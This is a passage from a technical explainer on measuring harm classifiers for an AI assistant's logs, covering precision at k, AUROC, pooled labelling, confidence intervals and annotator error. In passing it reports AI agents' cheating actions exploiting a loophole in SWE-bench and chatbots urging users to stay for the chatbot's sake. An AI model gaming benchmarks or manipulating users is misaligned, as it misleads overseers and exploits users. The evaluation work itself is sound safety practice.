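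If only ten texts in a collection have some property, P@50 for that property can't exceed 0.20, while for a common property it can reach 1. Average P@50 across properties therefore depends partly on how common the properties are, which is why Stanford NLP warns that P@k doesn't average well. Methods can still be compared fairly on the same searches, as Jiang and colleagues did.

### What P@k leaves out

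P@200 is the same whether the 140 harmful conversations come first or last among the 200. This order hardly matters if reviewers read all 200 the same day, but if they take a month, a conversation containing a threat to somebody's life could go unread for weeks.

P@200 also doesn't depend on anything below rank 200. The 160 harmful conversations missing from the list could be at ranks 201 to 360 or at the bottom of the log.

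P@k also counts every harmful item equally, so an insult adds as much to the score as a plan for a shooting. *Risk Is Not Review Value* (2026), a paper on reviewing wrong answers from language models, argues that a queue sorted only by the risk of error can waste reviewers' time, because the value of reviewing an answer also depends on how much harm it could do, whether a reviewer can repair it and how long that takes.

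If annotators label degrees of severity, a team can use a measure from search engine research called normalised discounted cumulative gain. It gives an item at rank m this many points:

(2^severity − 1) / log₂(1 + m)

The total is then divided by the total for a perfect ranking. With severity levels of 0, 1 and 2, a severe violation is worth 3 points at rank 1, 1.5 at rank 3 and about 0.39 at rank 200. The discount for rank suits search engines, whose users may give up after a few results. Reviewers who will read all 200 conversations would do better to add up the severity points without the discount.

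### Average precision and the area under the ROC curve

Average precision, another common measure, summarises the whole ranking. It is the mean of the precision values at the ranks of the harmful items. Suppose a list of ten items has three harmful ones, at ranks 1, 3 and 6. The precision at those ranks is 1/1, 2/3 and 3/6, so average precision is 0.72. If the harmful items were at ranks 4, 5 and 6, average precision would be 0.38, although P@6 is 0.50 in both cases. Average precision is approximately the area under the precision-recall curve, which plots precision against recall as the cutoff moves down the list.

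The ROC curve plots recall against the false-positive rate. The area under it, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful item scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counting as half. A random ranking has an AUROC of 0.5 and a perfect one has 1.

AUROC can be very misleading when harm is rare. Suppose a classifier puts 1,000 harmless conversations at the top of the company's log, followed immediately by all 300 harmful ones. Each harmful conversation outranks 98,700 of the 99,700 harmless ones, so AUROC is 0.99. But P@200 is zero, so reviewers who read the top 200 conversations would find nothing harmful. Average precision is 0.13, which is at least low enough to raise suspicion.

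If 60 of the 200 conversations on a list are harmless, and there are 99,700 harmless conversations in total, the false-positive rate at that cutoff is 60/99,700, or 0.06%. Everything the reviewers read therefore falls within the first 0.06% of the ROC curve's horizontal axis. *Comparison of Modern Multilingual Text Embedding Techniques for Hate Speech Detection Task* (2026) repeats the usual advice to prefer the precision-recall curve when one label is much rarer than the other.

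*Auditing the Judge* gives an exact form of this argument. Suppose a team could review any share of a collection, from none of it to all of it, and calculated the share of harmful items it would catch at each possible budget. With prevalence p, the average over all budgets is:

average recall = p/2 + (1 − p) × AUROC

AUROC gives every review budget equal weight, so reviewing 80% of the log counts as much as reviewing 5% of it. The company in the running example can read only 0.2% of its log, so nearly all of the AUROC score reflects budgets it will never have.

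The paper's experiments show that this can matter in practice. They compare two ways of finding a language model's wrong answers to maths problems. One asks the model whether its answer is right, and the other uses a probe, a small classifier trained on the model's internal activations. For one model and set of problems, comparing AUROC did not establish a difference between the two methods. Yet when a reviewer could check only 5% of the answers, the probe caught 9.3 percentage points more of the errors. With the same limit, it also caught between 1.3 and 22.5 points more in the other five settings.

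Average precision gives more weight to the top of the list, but it can still be higher for a classifier that finds fewer harmful conversations within the review budget. Suppose classifier A has 140 harmful conversations in its top 200 and ranks the other 160 last, while B has 120 in its top 200 and ranks the other 180 immediately below. B's average precision would be roughly 0.75 and A's 0.35, yet reviewers who read 200 conversations would find 20 more harmful ones with A. B's higher score reflects its advantage with a larger budget, since reviewers who could read 380 conversations would find all 300 harmful ones with B and still only 140 with A.

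Both measures are hard to use on real traffic, mainly because they require labels for the whole collection, or for a representative sample with enough harmful items in it. Researchers therefore tend to calculate them on labelled test sets. Markov and colleagues compared their classifier with Google's Perspective by the area under the precision-recall curve. On OpenAI's test data, theirs scored 0.80 for hateful content and Perspective scored 0.69. On comments from Jigsaw, Perspective's developer, theirs scored 0.85 for insults and Perspective scored 0.88. Each classifier did better on data labelled under its developer's definitions, so the choice of test set can determine which classifier scores higher.

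Average precision and P@k both rank items by score, so neither works well for a system that only answers yes or no. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026), for instance, uses average precision for classifiers that give scores but reports precision and recall for GPT-5.1.

### Pooling the two lists

To compare A and B, the company could have annotators label A's top 200 and then B's. But the two lists have 100 conversations in common, which annotators would label twice, perhaps differently. Annotators might also become more lenient as they went along, which would lower the score of whichever list they read second. If they overlooked one in ten of the harmful conversations on that list, B's P@200 would fall from 0.60 to 0.54 if B came second. If A came second, its P@200 would fall from 0.70 to 0.63, reducing its lead over B from 0.10 to 0.03.

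Search engine researchers avoid this by pooling the lists. Here, the company shuffles the 300 different conversations together for blind labelling, and annotators label each one once. Any drift in their standards then affects both classifiers' scores about equally. The company uses the labels to calculate P@200 for each list.

| Conversations | Number | Harmful |
|---|---|---|
| On both lists | 100 | 90 |
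| Only on A's list | 100 | 50 |
| Only on B's list | 100 | 30 |
| A's top 200 | 200 | 140 |
| B's top 200 | 200 | 120 |

A's P@200 is 0.70 and B's is 0.60. The two top-200 lists share 100 conversations, 90 of them harmful, so A's lead comes entirely from the other 100 in each list, where A has 50 harmful conversations and B has 30.

This helps a company that can read only 200 conversations. If it only wants to know which classifier is better, it can skip the conversations on both lists and label the 200 that appear on just one. It will learn that A finds 20 more violations than B, but not the P@200 of either. Reviewers will also find only 80 violations this way, whereas they would have found 140 by reading A's list.

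If the company later tries a classifier C, and 80 of C's top 200 conversations aren't in the pool made from A's and B's lists, annotators have to label those 80 as well. Counting the unlabelled conversations as harmless would lower C's precision at 200 for any harmful conversations it found that A and B missed.

Pooling also works with flags instead of ranks. In *Measuring Risk, Not Harm*, Akpinar, Kim and colleagues (2026) built detectors for eight kinds of risky chatbot behaviour, such as claiming to be conscious or urging users to stay for the chatbot's sake. They compared a simple linear model with a cascade, which used a linear model to pick out candidates and a language model to confirm them. They ran both on conversations with a companion chatbot, sampled 100 cases that either had flagged, and judged them without knowing which had flagged each case. After weighting for how the sample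 was drawn, precision was 76.3% for the cascade and 38.1% for the linear model, with wide confidence intervals.

Unlike P@k, these figures don't hold the number of flags constant. The cascade was probably stricter here, as on another set of conversations, where it flagged 14.9% of responses and the linear model flagged 37.8%. A stricter system usually has higher precision even if it ranks items no better. To compare the two at equal k, the team could have sorted the cascade's confirmed cases by the linear model's score and taken the same number from the top of each list.

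Akpinar and colleagues also point out that checking flags from live traffic exposes users' conversations to reviewers, and suggest testing on synthetic or public data first. That protects users, but a company can't use the results to predict P@200 on its own log, where the harm may be much rarer.

### How certain the difference is

If annotators label all 200 conversations on A's list, A's P@200 for this log has no sampling error, though some labels may be wrong. A confidence interval is still useful for estimating how A would do on similar logs, such as next month's. Calculating one means treating the 200 conversations as a random draw from those that A would put at the top of such logs.

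The Wilson interval suits a proportion such as P@k. If P is the observed value and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence, the interval is:

[P + z²/2k ± z√(P(1 − P)/k + z²/4k²)] / (1 + z²/k)

The Wilson interval is 0.63 to 0.76 for A and 0.53 to 0.67 for B. The more familiar formula, P ± z√(P(1 − P)/k), gives almost the same result here but becomes unreliable when P is near 0 or 1. With 48 harmful items out of 50, its upper limit is 1.01, which is impossible, while the Wilson interval is 0.87 to 0.99.

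With only 50 items, confidence intervals are wide. *When Technically Plausible Advice Is Unsafe* (2026) assesses the advice AI systems give people who face abuse through technology, using 50 responses from each system. GPT gave damaging guidance in 26% of its responses and Gemini in 16%. The Wilson intervals are 15.9–39.6% and 8.3–28.5%, so the difference could easily be due to sampling chance.

The intervals for A and B overlap as well, but that doesn't mean the classifiers are equally good. The company should calculate an interval for the difference, using only the unshared conversations:

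standard error = √(100 × 0.5 × 0.5 + 100 × 0.3 × 0.7) / 200 = 0.034

The difference is therefore 0.10 ± 0.07, or 0.03 to 0.17. Treating the lists as if they shared no conversations would give 0.10 ± 0.09, because the formula would count random variation in the shared conversations, even though that variation affects both classifiers equally. Both intervals exclude zero here. If A had found 136 harmful conversations instead of 140, only the correct interval would exclude zero, and the company might have dismissed a real difference by using the other one.

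Akpinar and colleagues used a paired method of this kind to compare their linear model with a more complex neural network. Average precision over the eight behaviours was 0.816 for the linear model and 0.811 for the network. A bootstrap that resampled related prompts together gave an interval of −0.064 to 0.054 for the network's advantage, so neither model was clearly better.

### The choice of k

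A has higher precision than B at k = 200, but B could have higher precision at another cutoff. Suppose the harmful conversations are distributed as follows.

| Ranks | Harmful on A's list | Harmful on B's list | Share for A | Share for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–50 | 40 | 48 | 0.80 | 0.96 |
| 51–200 | 100 | 72 | 0.67 | 0.48 |
| 1–200 | 140 | 120 | 0.70 | 0.60 |

B is nearly always right about its 50 highest-scoring conversations, but gets much worse after that. A company that can read only 50 conversations should choose B, and one that can read 200 should choose A. Someone who has seen the labels and prefers B can make it look clearly better by reporting only an accurate P@50.

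The company should therefore set k before labelling, based on how much its reviewers can read. At 25 seconds per conversation, the pace of the misinformation search, 200 conversations take less than an hour and a half. If reviewers need five minutes to read each conversation properly and record a decision, the same 200 take about 17 hours.

The company should also report P@k at a few smaller cutoffs, such as 50 and 100, and say which cutoff it chose in advance. These need no extra labeling, because the top 200 already contains the top 50 and the top 100. They would also show that the choice of classifier depends on staffing, and that the company should reconsider B if it lost most of its reviewers. However, estimates at smaller cutoffs are less certain. The interval for A's P@50 runs from 0.67 to 0.89, almost twice as wide as the one for its P@200.

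The company could combine the lists by taking B's top 50 and filling the other 150 places from A's. The combined list could well beat either classifier, but a fair test would need a new log because the idea came from looking at these labels.

### Ties at the cutoff

Language models used as classifiers often give coarse scores, which leave many items tied. In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026), a language model scored about 391,000 chat messages from 0 to 10 on how well each matched a description such as "concerns harm". The team counted a message as a match if it scored at least 7, or at least 9 for some descriptions. Because only 11 scores were possible, a cutoff at rank 200 would almost certainly fall within a large group of tied messages.

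Suppose a classifier like this scores 120 of the company's conversations 10 and another 400 of them 9. Reviewers checking the top 200 would read all the 10s and 80 of the 9s. If 108 of the 10s and 100 of the 9s are harmful, a random choice of 80 9s will contain 20 harmful ones on average, for a P@200 of 0.64. Depending on which 80 the company picks, P@200 could be anywhere from 0.54 to 0.94. Sorting tied conversations by date or user name could bias the sample, because violations may cluster on certain days or accounts, so the company should pick at random. It would have to label all 520 conversations to calculate the exact average of 0.64.

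A better solution is to use finer scores. *Auditing the Judge* asks a language model a yes-or-no question about each conversation and scores the conversation by the probability the model assigned to "yes" divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no". Two conversations that would both get a "yes" might then score 0.91 and 0.97. This works only if the model's provider makes the probabilities available.

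### Results for each kind of harm

A single P@200 can hide large differences in the kinds of harm that classifiers find. Suppose 125 of the 140 violations on A's list are sexual content and 15 concern self-harm, while 60 of B's 120 concern self-harm. A company mainly worried about suicide should choose B, despite its lower P@200.

Precision often varies by category within one system. In *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (2026), two of the researchers judged 1,000 posts that Bluesky's moderation service had labelled. Precision was 0.937 for nudity, 0.919 for self-harm, 0.856 for sexual content and 0.802 for graphic media.

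How a team combines several scores into one ranking affects which harms reach the top. Ovalle and colleagues suggest sorting conversations by the highest of their classifier's 14 category scores for general review, or using the categories separately to set different thresholds and actions. Sorting by the highest score is simple, but if the classifier tends to score sexual content higher than self-harm, sexual content will fill the list. Separate lists guarantee every category some places, but dividing 200 readings among 14 categories leaves about 14 for each, far too few to compare two classifiers on any one category.

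Rare categories also need a smaller k. If hateful threats were as rare in the company's log as in OpenAI's 2022 prompts, there would be about 17 of them, and P@200 for that category couldn't exceed 0.085. R-precision avoids this ceiling by setting k to the number of harmful items, so a perfect classifier always scores 1. But it requires knowing that number or having a good estimate of it.

### Near-duplicates

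People who want an AI assistant to break its rules often try the same prompt repeatedly with small changes. A classifier that recognises one version tends to give them all similar scores, so they appear together near the top of the list. Suppose 61 of the 140 violations on A's list are versions of a single prompt, while B's 120 are all different. Counting those 61 as one leaves A with 80 distinct violations. A still has the higher P@200, but B has found far more violations that the company didn't know about.

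Near-duplicates also make confidence intervals too narrow, as messages from the same conversation do. If the annotators decided that the repeated prompt was harmless after all, A would lose 61 violations at once and its P@200 would fall to about 0.40.

Whether duplicates should count depends on how the company uses the flags. If it suspends every account that breaks its policy, 61 accounts using the same prompt should count as 61 cases. If it wants to find new kinds of misuse, it should group similar conversations before labelling, show reviewers one or two from each group, and report the number of distinct groups alongside P@k.

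Zhong and colleagues designed Hodoscope's ranking to show reviewers different behaviours instead of the same trick repeatedly. After the first action, Hodoscope chooses each new one by multiplying its distinctiveness by its distance from those already chosen. In the SWE-bench collection, all 132 cheating actions exploited the same loophole, so a list with 20 of them at the top would have a perfect P@20, but reviewers would learn nothing new after the first. The team therefore reports hits in the top 20 but not at larger cutoffs, where the ranking is designed to show more varied behaviour.

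Its main measure is the rank of the first confirmed case. On average, a reviewer using Hodoscope found one at rank 1 on Commit0, 3 on SWE-bench and 4 on ImpossibleBench, compared with 6, 29 and 91 when reading in random order. In the company's log, a reviewer reading at random would need to read about 330 conversations to find the first violation. This measure is sensible when one example is enough to expose a problem, such as a loophole that developers can close. It reveals little about a classifier meant to find as many of the 300 harmful conversations as possible, because it depends on a single item.

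## How labelling errors change precision at top-k

In the comparison of A and B, A's top 200 contained 140 violations and B's contained 120, assuming every label was correct. Suppose those are the true numbers, but annotators correctly label 90% of harmful conversations (their sensitivity) and 95% of harmless ones (their specificity).

On A's list, the annotators recognise 126 of the 140 violations and also label 3 of the 60 harmless conversations harmful. They therefore count 129 violations, and the measured P@200 is 0.645 instead of 0.70. On B's list, they recognise 108 of the 120 violations and label 4 of the 80 harmless conversations harmful. That makes 112 violations, and the measured P@200 is 0.56 instead of 0.60.

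In general, with true precision P, sensitivity Se and specificity Sp:

measured precision = P × Se + (1 − P)(1 − Sp)

If the annotators are equally accurate on both lists, the measured difference in precision is the true difference multiplied by Se + Sp − 1. Here that factor is 0.85, so the gap of 0.10 shrinks to 0.085 and A stays ahead. The factor, called Youden's J, is 1 for perfect annotators and 0 for annotators who label at random. Such errors don't reverse the order on average, but they make it harder to establish because they shrink the gap while its sampling interval stays at about ±0.07.

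Labelling errors can also make a classifier look better than it is. With these annotators, measured precision is too low when true precision is above one third and too high when it is below. A classifier with a true P@200 of 0.10 would have a measured P@200 of 0.135.

### Correcting the estimate

Solving the formula for P gives a correction:

P = (measured precision + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

For A, this is (0.645 + 0.95 − 1) / 0.85 = 0.70. Epidemiologists call the formula the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper on estimating how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect screening test.

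To use it, the company needs to know Se and Sp, which it could estimate by having an expert relabel a random part of the list. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) estimates both rates this way, treating the expert's labels as correct. The expert has to see some conversations that the annotators labelled harmless, because any violations they missed are among those.

Suppose the expert rereads 60 of A's 200 conversations and considers 42 harmful and 18 harmless. The annotators had labelled 38 of the 42 and 17 of the 18 correctly, so Se is about 0.905 and Sp about 0.944. The corrected precision is 0.69, close to the true 0.70. But 42 conversations are too few to measure sensitivity well. The 95% Wilson interval for Se runs from 0.78 to 0.96, and across that range the corrected precision falls from 0.81 to 0.65. This uncertainty is larger than the error of about 0.055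 that the correction was meant to remove.

A confidence interval for the corrected figure should therefore include the uncertainty in Se and Sp, as *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) cites earlier work showing that the corrected estimate can have a larger average squared error than the raw one. The problem gets worse as J falls, because the formula divides by J.

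Fiedler had better results with a method called PPI++, which starts from the expert's labels and adjusts the estimate for how typical the checked conversations were. In the example, the expert considered 70% of the 60 checked conversations harmful. The annotators had labelled 65% of those 60 harmful, compared with 64.5% of the full list, so the 60 had a slightly higher share of apparent violations than the rest. PPI++ subtracts a fraction of that 0.5-point difference from the expert's 70%. If the annotators are poor, the fraction falls to zero and the estimate uses only the expert's labels.

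### The same annotators on random traffic

These annotators lower A's precision by about 8% of its value, which many companies could live with. They would do much more damage if the company used them to estimate how common violations are in its whole log. True prevalence is 0.3%, but they would report:

0.003 × 0.90 + 0.997 × 0.05 = 0.0526, or 5.3%

That is more than 17 times too high, for the same reason that kappa collapses when harm is rare.

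Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, faced this problem at Pinterest, where a language model labels a daily sample of what users see. They calculate that if 0.1% of views are violations, a labeller that wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless views will produce about as many false violations as real ones.

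The correction works in principle here too, but it requires a very accurate estimate of specificity. If the company believed its annotators' specificity was 95.5% when it was really 95%, it would estimate prevalence at 0.9%. If it believed 94.5%, the estimate would be below zero. On A's list, the same half-point mistake would change the corrected precision by less than 0.01. Dobi and colleagues apply the correction only when the false-positive rate reaches about a tenth of measured prevalence, or when the labelling model's bias is large enough to be mistaken for a real trend. They also do most of their checking on harmless items.

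*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applies the correction to less extreme rates. A language model judged whether two reviewers of a scientific paper had made the same criticism, with a sensitivity of 87.1% and a specificity of 96.8%. The correction lowers a raw figure of 5% to about 2% but leaves one of 20% almost unchanged, because missed matches and false matches cancel out near 20%.

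When a judge reports no defects, the formula's corrected estimate is zero or negative, whatever the judge's error rates are. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), an automated judge reported none in a batch of an AI agent's work, and human reviewers then confirmed 23. The paper also warns against combining rates measured on different units. For instance, a company that measured its annotators' sensitivity on single messages shouldn't use it to correct labels of whole conversations.

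### What a majority vote repairs

The company could instead have three annotators label each conversation and go with the majority. If they err independently, at least two of them will wrongly call a harmless conversation harmful with this probability:

3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ = 0.00725

They will catch a harmful one with this probability:

3 × 0.90² × 0.10 + 0.90³ = 0.972

A vote of three lowers measured prevalence from 5.3% to 1.0%, still more than three times the true prevalence. A vote of five would lower it to 0.4%. On A's list, a vote of three would raise measured precision from 0.645 to 0.683.

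The third annotator only has to read a conversation if the other two disagree. That would happen for about 15% of A's list, so a vote takes 2.15 readings per conversation on average. At that rate, the company's 200 readings would cover only about 93 conversations. For choosing between A and B, 200 single labels will often be better, since random errors don't change their order.

Majority voting improves labels much less when annotators misread the same conversations. Dobi and colleagues compared single human reviews with the majority of three, using experts' labels as the reference. In one policy area, the vote raised recall by only 2.8 percentage points. One language model's recall was 8.2 points higher than a single reviewer's, so a single reviewer must have missed at least 8.2% of violations. If the reviewers' errors were independent, the vote should have added at least 6 points, unless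 a single reviewer missed more than a third of all violations. The reviewers probably overlooked many of the same items.

### When the better classifier looks worse

So far the annotators have been equally accurate on both lists. Suppose instead that they still accept 5% of A's harmless conversations but 40% of B's, and recognise 90% of the violations on each. B's measured precision becomes:

0.60 × 0.90 + 0.40 × 0.40 = 0.70

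A's measured precision is still 0.645, so B appears to be ahead, and the company would choose the classifier that finds 20 fewer violations. The two would tie if annotators labelled 21 of B's 80 harmless conversations, or about 26%, as violations.

Differences in sensitivity can have the same effect. If A is good at finding coded requests that annotators don't recognise as harmful, they might confirm only 75% of its violations but 95% of B's. With specificity at 95% for both, A would score lower because it finds harm that people overlook, with a measured precision of 0.54 against B's 0.59.

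Shuffling the two lists together doesn't prevent either problem, because the conversations themselves differ.

Fiedler found a reversal like this in real data. Two language models answered biology questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark, and other language models judged whether the answers were right. Gemma 3 12B was actually 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but it was about 12 points behind in the raw judgements. The judges were much worse at assessing Gemma's answers, with a J of 0.09 or 0.18 depending on the judge, compared with 0.38 or 0.53 for Qwen's.

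Correcting both models' scores with a single set of error rates made the result worse. It put Gemma 22 to 33 points behind, with confidence intervals that excluded a tie. With separate error rates for each model, the Rogan–Gladen intervals were too wide to be useful. PPI++, which also used separate expert labels for each model, put Gemma ahead but exaggerated its lead. Fiedler advises measuring a judge's accuracy on each model before applying one correction to both. The company should likewise check its annotators on A's list and on B's, even though that doubles the expert's work.

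### Why annotators accept one classifier's mistakes

A gap as wide as 5% against 40% could arise if B's mistakes are more borderline than A's. If A's are mostly questions from gardeners about killing weeds and B's are mostly requests from novelists for realistic details of a poisoning, the same annotators will have a much lower specificity on B's list. At Pinterest, experts who reviewed the labelling model's false positives typically found borderline material.

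Annotators may also make the same errors as a classifier. If the company trained B on labels from the same annotators, and they tend to treat any detailed talk of weapons as a threat, B will have learned to score such talk highly. Its list will then fill with the harmless conversations that they are most likely to mislabel, and part of its measured precision will come from repeating their mistakes. If annotators can see the scores, the problem gets worse when B gives its borderline cases 0.98 and A gives its own 0.80, because the higher scores may sway them.

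Search engine research has direct evidence that disagreement between assessors depends on rank. In *Assessor disagreement and document retrieval depth* (2012), William Webber and colleagues used documents that several assessors had judged for the same searches. They modelled the chance that a second assessor would call a document relevant, given the first assessor's verdict and how highly a group of search systems had ranked the document. A second assessor almost always confirmed a "relevant" verdict on a highly ranked document but overturned about half of those on low-ranked ones. "Irrelevant" verdicts were rarely overturned on low-ranked documents, but a second assessor was very likely to disagree with the few given to highly ranked ones.

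The harmless conversations near the top of a classifier's list are therefore probably the ones whose labels depend most on who reads them. Annotators' error rates on the whole log are a poor guide to their error rates near the top. Webber's team tested this by simulating a second assessor with the same error rates at every rank. This simulation put the systems' average precision at half its real value or less, while one that took rank into account came much closer.

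An expert could expose the reversal in the example without relabelling both lists in full. Annotators labelled 140 of B's conversations harmful, 32 of them wrongly, and 129 of A's, 3 of them wrongly. If the expert reread 30 of the conversations labelled harmful from each list, they would overturn about seven of B's labels and one of A's. This check wouldn't find violations the annotators had missed, but the difference would be reason enough not to choose B yet.

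### The evidence from search engines

Search engine researchers have studied unreliable judges for decades, and their results are more reassuring than the examples above. The standard study is *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Measurement of Retrieval Effectiveness* (Voorhees, 2000). It used data from TREC, a programme run by the US standards agency NIST in which research groups test their search systems on the same queries and documents. For each of 48 queries, three assessors from NIST's pool of 14 judged documents.

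The assessors often disagreed. Voorhees measured overlap, the number of documents that two assessors both call relevant divided by the number that at least one of them calls relevant. Overlap with the original assessor was 0.42 for one alternative assessor and 0.49 for the other. Those figures overstate agreement, because the second round of judging included most of the documents originally judged relevant but only a sample of the rest. Webber and colleagues estimate that overlap across all the judged documents was 0.30 to 0.35.

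Voorhees then ranked the search systems using different combinations of the assessors' judgements and compared the rankings with Kendall's tau. Tau is the share of system pairs that are in the same order in both rankings, minus the share in opposite orders. Tau averaged 0.938, so about 97% of pairs kept their order. NIST reports similar results for other queries, measures and types of assessor.

The measured-precision formula helps explain how both findings can be true. If the original assessor's labels are the reference, Webber's figures imply that one of the alternative assessors had a sensitivity of about 51% and a specificity of about 95%. J would then be 0.46, so measured gaps in precision between systems would shrink by more than half. But if the assessor was about equally accurate on every system's results, the systems' ranking would stay the same.

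Voorhees says in a set of slides, *Philosophy of IR Evaluation*, that absolute scores change with the assessor and that only comparisons on the same collection are meaningful. A company that promises its board a P@200 of at least 0.70 is relying on an absolute score, which could change if a different assessor labelled the same items.

*Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Shelf Life of Test Collections* (Parry, Fröbe and colleagues, 2025) repeated the experiment on a newer collection, TREC Deep Learning 2019, which has 43 short queries with no description of what the user wanted. Eight researchers rejudged the passages, two for each query. When the team reduced the four relevance grades to two, the new judges' kappas with the original labels were only 0.28 to 0.31, and overlap was 0.45 to 0.48. System rankings were again stable, with a tau of 0.88 to 0.90.

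Rankings were least stable among systems that used large language models or had learned from them. Some pairs often swapped places under new judgements even though their scores were far apart. Judges' errors would produce this pattern if they affected some kinds of system more than others, though the study can't establish the cause. Parry's team suspects that years of development on the same popular collection have fitted some systems to the original judges' opinions.

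The team also scored the new judges as if they were search systems, sorting the passages by the judges' grades. Against the original labels, the judges' normalised discounted cumulative gain for the first ten results was about 0.81 out of 1. The best systems had already reached 0.78 to 0.80. Above 0.81, a further gain may only mean that a system is better at predicting one assessor's taste. This is consistent with the finding that a model can beat human agreement, but it makes such a result harder to interpret. If A and B both agreed with the company's annotators as well as a second team would, an expert would need to confirm any further gains in P@200.

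A high tau can also be less impressive than it sounds. In *Don't Use LLMs to Make Relevance Judgments* (2024), Ian Soboroff recalls that when he read Voorhees's result, he wondered what would happen if relevance labels were assigned at random. The resulting rankings correlated moderately with the official ones, but they misplaced the best systems. Part of the agreement arises because the systems vary widely in quality, and almost any labels will separate a good system from a terrible one.

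Systematic errors are more dangerous than random ones. In *The Effect of Assessor Errors on IR System Evaluation*, Carterette and Soboroff found that systematic errors can have a large effect on rankings even when average scores are robust. Webber and colleagues report that in these simulations, conservative assessors left the rankings stable, but liberal assessors, who judge too many documents relevant, disrupted them. The reversal between A and B also came from annotators who were too liberal.

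### From many queries to one policy

Voorhees's TREC rankings averaged each system's results over 48 queries, with different assessors for different queries, so an assessor who was too generous to one system on one query had little effect on the average. The company has one policy, one ranked list from each classifier and perhaps two annotators, so one annotator's errors can have a much larger effect on how its classifiers compare.

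Suppose annotators' quirks shift the measured gap between two classifiers by a random amount on each list, with a standard deviation of 0.10. If the true gap is also 0.10, the wrong classifier will score higher about 16% of the time on a single list. If the gap is averaged over 48 lists with independent quirks, the standard deviation falls to 0.014 and a reversal becomes practically impossible.

Results for a single query in the TREC data could be very unreliable. Voorhees dropped one query because an assessor found no relevant documents for it. If the company had only one policy and its labels came out the same way, A and B would both have a P@200 of zero. The relationship between rank and disagreement also varied widely between queries in Webber's analysis. Even when results were averaged over queries, simulated changes of assessor made the difference between two systems gain or lose statistical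 significance in about a tenth of pairs.

The closest parallel to the company's task may be the TREC Legal Track, where teams searched large document collections for material relevant to a legal request. Some teams put a great deal of human work into their searches, including training classifiers. Teams could appeal assessors' decisions to a senior authority. Webber and colleagues note that correcting the assessors' errors greatly changed the teams' relative scores, unlike in Voorhees's study.

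The company has one advantage over TREC, because it can write a codebook that settles in advance what Parry's judges had to guess about a user's meaning. For a query about speech disorders caused by cerebral palsy, one judge imagined a worried sibling, while the other imagined a specialist and rejected nearly every passage. A good codebook prevents such differences. Abdelnasser's experts, for instance, had kappas more than twice as high as those in Parry's study, so their labels depended less on who assigned them.

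The company can also recover some of the benefit of averaging by repeating the comparison on several months' logs with different pairs of annotators, and calculating P@200 separately from each annotator's labels. If A leads every time, the result probably doesn't depend on one person's judgement. If the leader varies, the company should have an expert read the conversations that appear on only one list and that the annotators labelled differently, because those conversations determine the order.

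## Estimating the harm that a classifier misses

A's P@200 of 0.70 means that its list holds 140 violations, which is 47% of the 300 in the log. The other 160 are among the 99,800 conversations below the list, which P@200 doesn't measure even when the labels are flawless. To find out how much harm A is missing, the company has to estimate A's recall by reading some conversations that A ranked low.

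### Why top-ranked labels can't yield recall

Recall depends on the number of harmful conversations in the whole log, which can't be counted from labels at the top of the list alone. The company could try to extrapolate from the fall in the harmful share, from 80% of A's first 50 conversations to 67% of the next 150, but that only works for harm that A can partly detect. If some users have invented a code that A can't detect, their conversations may score as low as conversations about recipes, and labelling the top 200 wouldn't reveal them.

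The lists are still enough to compare A and B. Recall at 200 is 140 divided by the total number of violations in the log for A, and 120 divided by the same total for B, so A finds 17% more violations whatever the total is. B's list contains 30 violations that A's list lacks, so the log has at least 170, and A's recall is at most 82%.

Capture–recapture, a method ecologists use to count animals, underestimates the total here. B's list contains 90 of A's 140 violations, or 64%. If B found 64% of all violations, its 120 would imply a total of about 187, but the true total is 300. The method assumes that A and B find violations independently, but both tend to catch the blatant ones and miss the subtle ones. For the same reason, Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison (2026), in *Accounting for Trust and Safety*, reject capture–recapture as a way to combine a platform's audits with its users' appeals.

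Three authors at Meta propose using confirmed user reports to set a ceiling on recall. If a service removed T violating items, and reports later led it to remove C more that it had wrongly left up, its recall can't exceed T/(T + C). In their hypothetical example, a service removes a million items and confirms 140,000 misses. Its recall is at most 87.7%, which shows without any sampling that it has missed a 95% target. T must include violations removed by every route, or the ceiling will be too low.

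This ceiling on recall holds even if few people report harmful content, but a lack of reports doesn't show that recall is high. The ceiling would probably be of little use for an AI assistant, because someone who asks for help with a crime is unlikely to report the answer.

### A random sample of the rest

The simplest way to estimate what A missed is to read a random sample of the other 99,800 conversations. A sample of 1,000 would contain 1.6 violations on average. An expert should confirm each "harmful" label, since even one false label per thousand conversations would badly distort the estimate.

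There is about a one in five chance that the sample contains no violations, and A could still have missed some. If a share p of the conversations is harmful, the chance of finding none in a sample of n is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. If 1,000 readings turn up no violations, the 95% upper limit on p is 0.3%, or about 300 missed conversations, so A's recall could be as low as 32%.

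Finding a few violations doesn't make the estimate much more precise. If reviewers found two, the estimate would be 200 missed conversations, with a 95% interval from 24 to about 720. A's recall could then be from 16% to 85%.

*Estimating the prevalence of rare events*, Liu's 2019 account of how YouTube measures policy violations, says that a sample must contain roughly 100 violations for an error of no more than 20%. At 1.6 violations per thousand conversations, the company would have to read about 62,000 conversations to find that many. A sample of 1,000 can still show that a classifier is missing a very large number of violations. If A had missed 3,000, reviewers would find about 30 of them in the sample.

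### Two samples from Bluesky

Random samples are more informative where harm is more common. *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* measured precision on posts that the moderation service had labelled, and found high figures, such as 0.919 for self-harm and 1.000 for "porn". It measured recall on a separate sample of 1,000 posts from the full stream, labelled or not.

Annotators judged 27 posts in the second sample harmful, and the service had labelled six of them. Recall was therefore 0.222, with a Wilson interval from 0.11 to 0.41. A reader could not tell from the precision figures alone that the service was missing most of the harm. Harmful posts are about a ninth as common in the company's log, so a sample of the same size would contain about three, too few for even this rough estimate.

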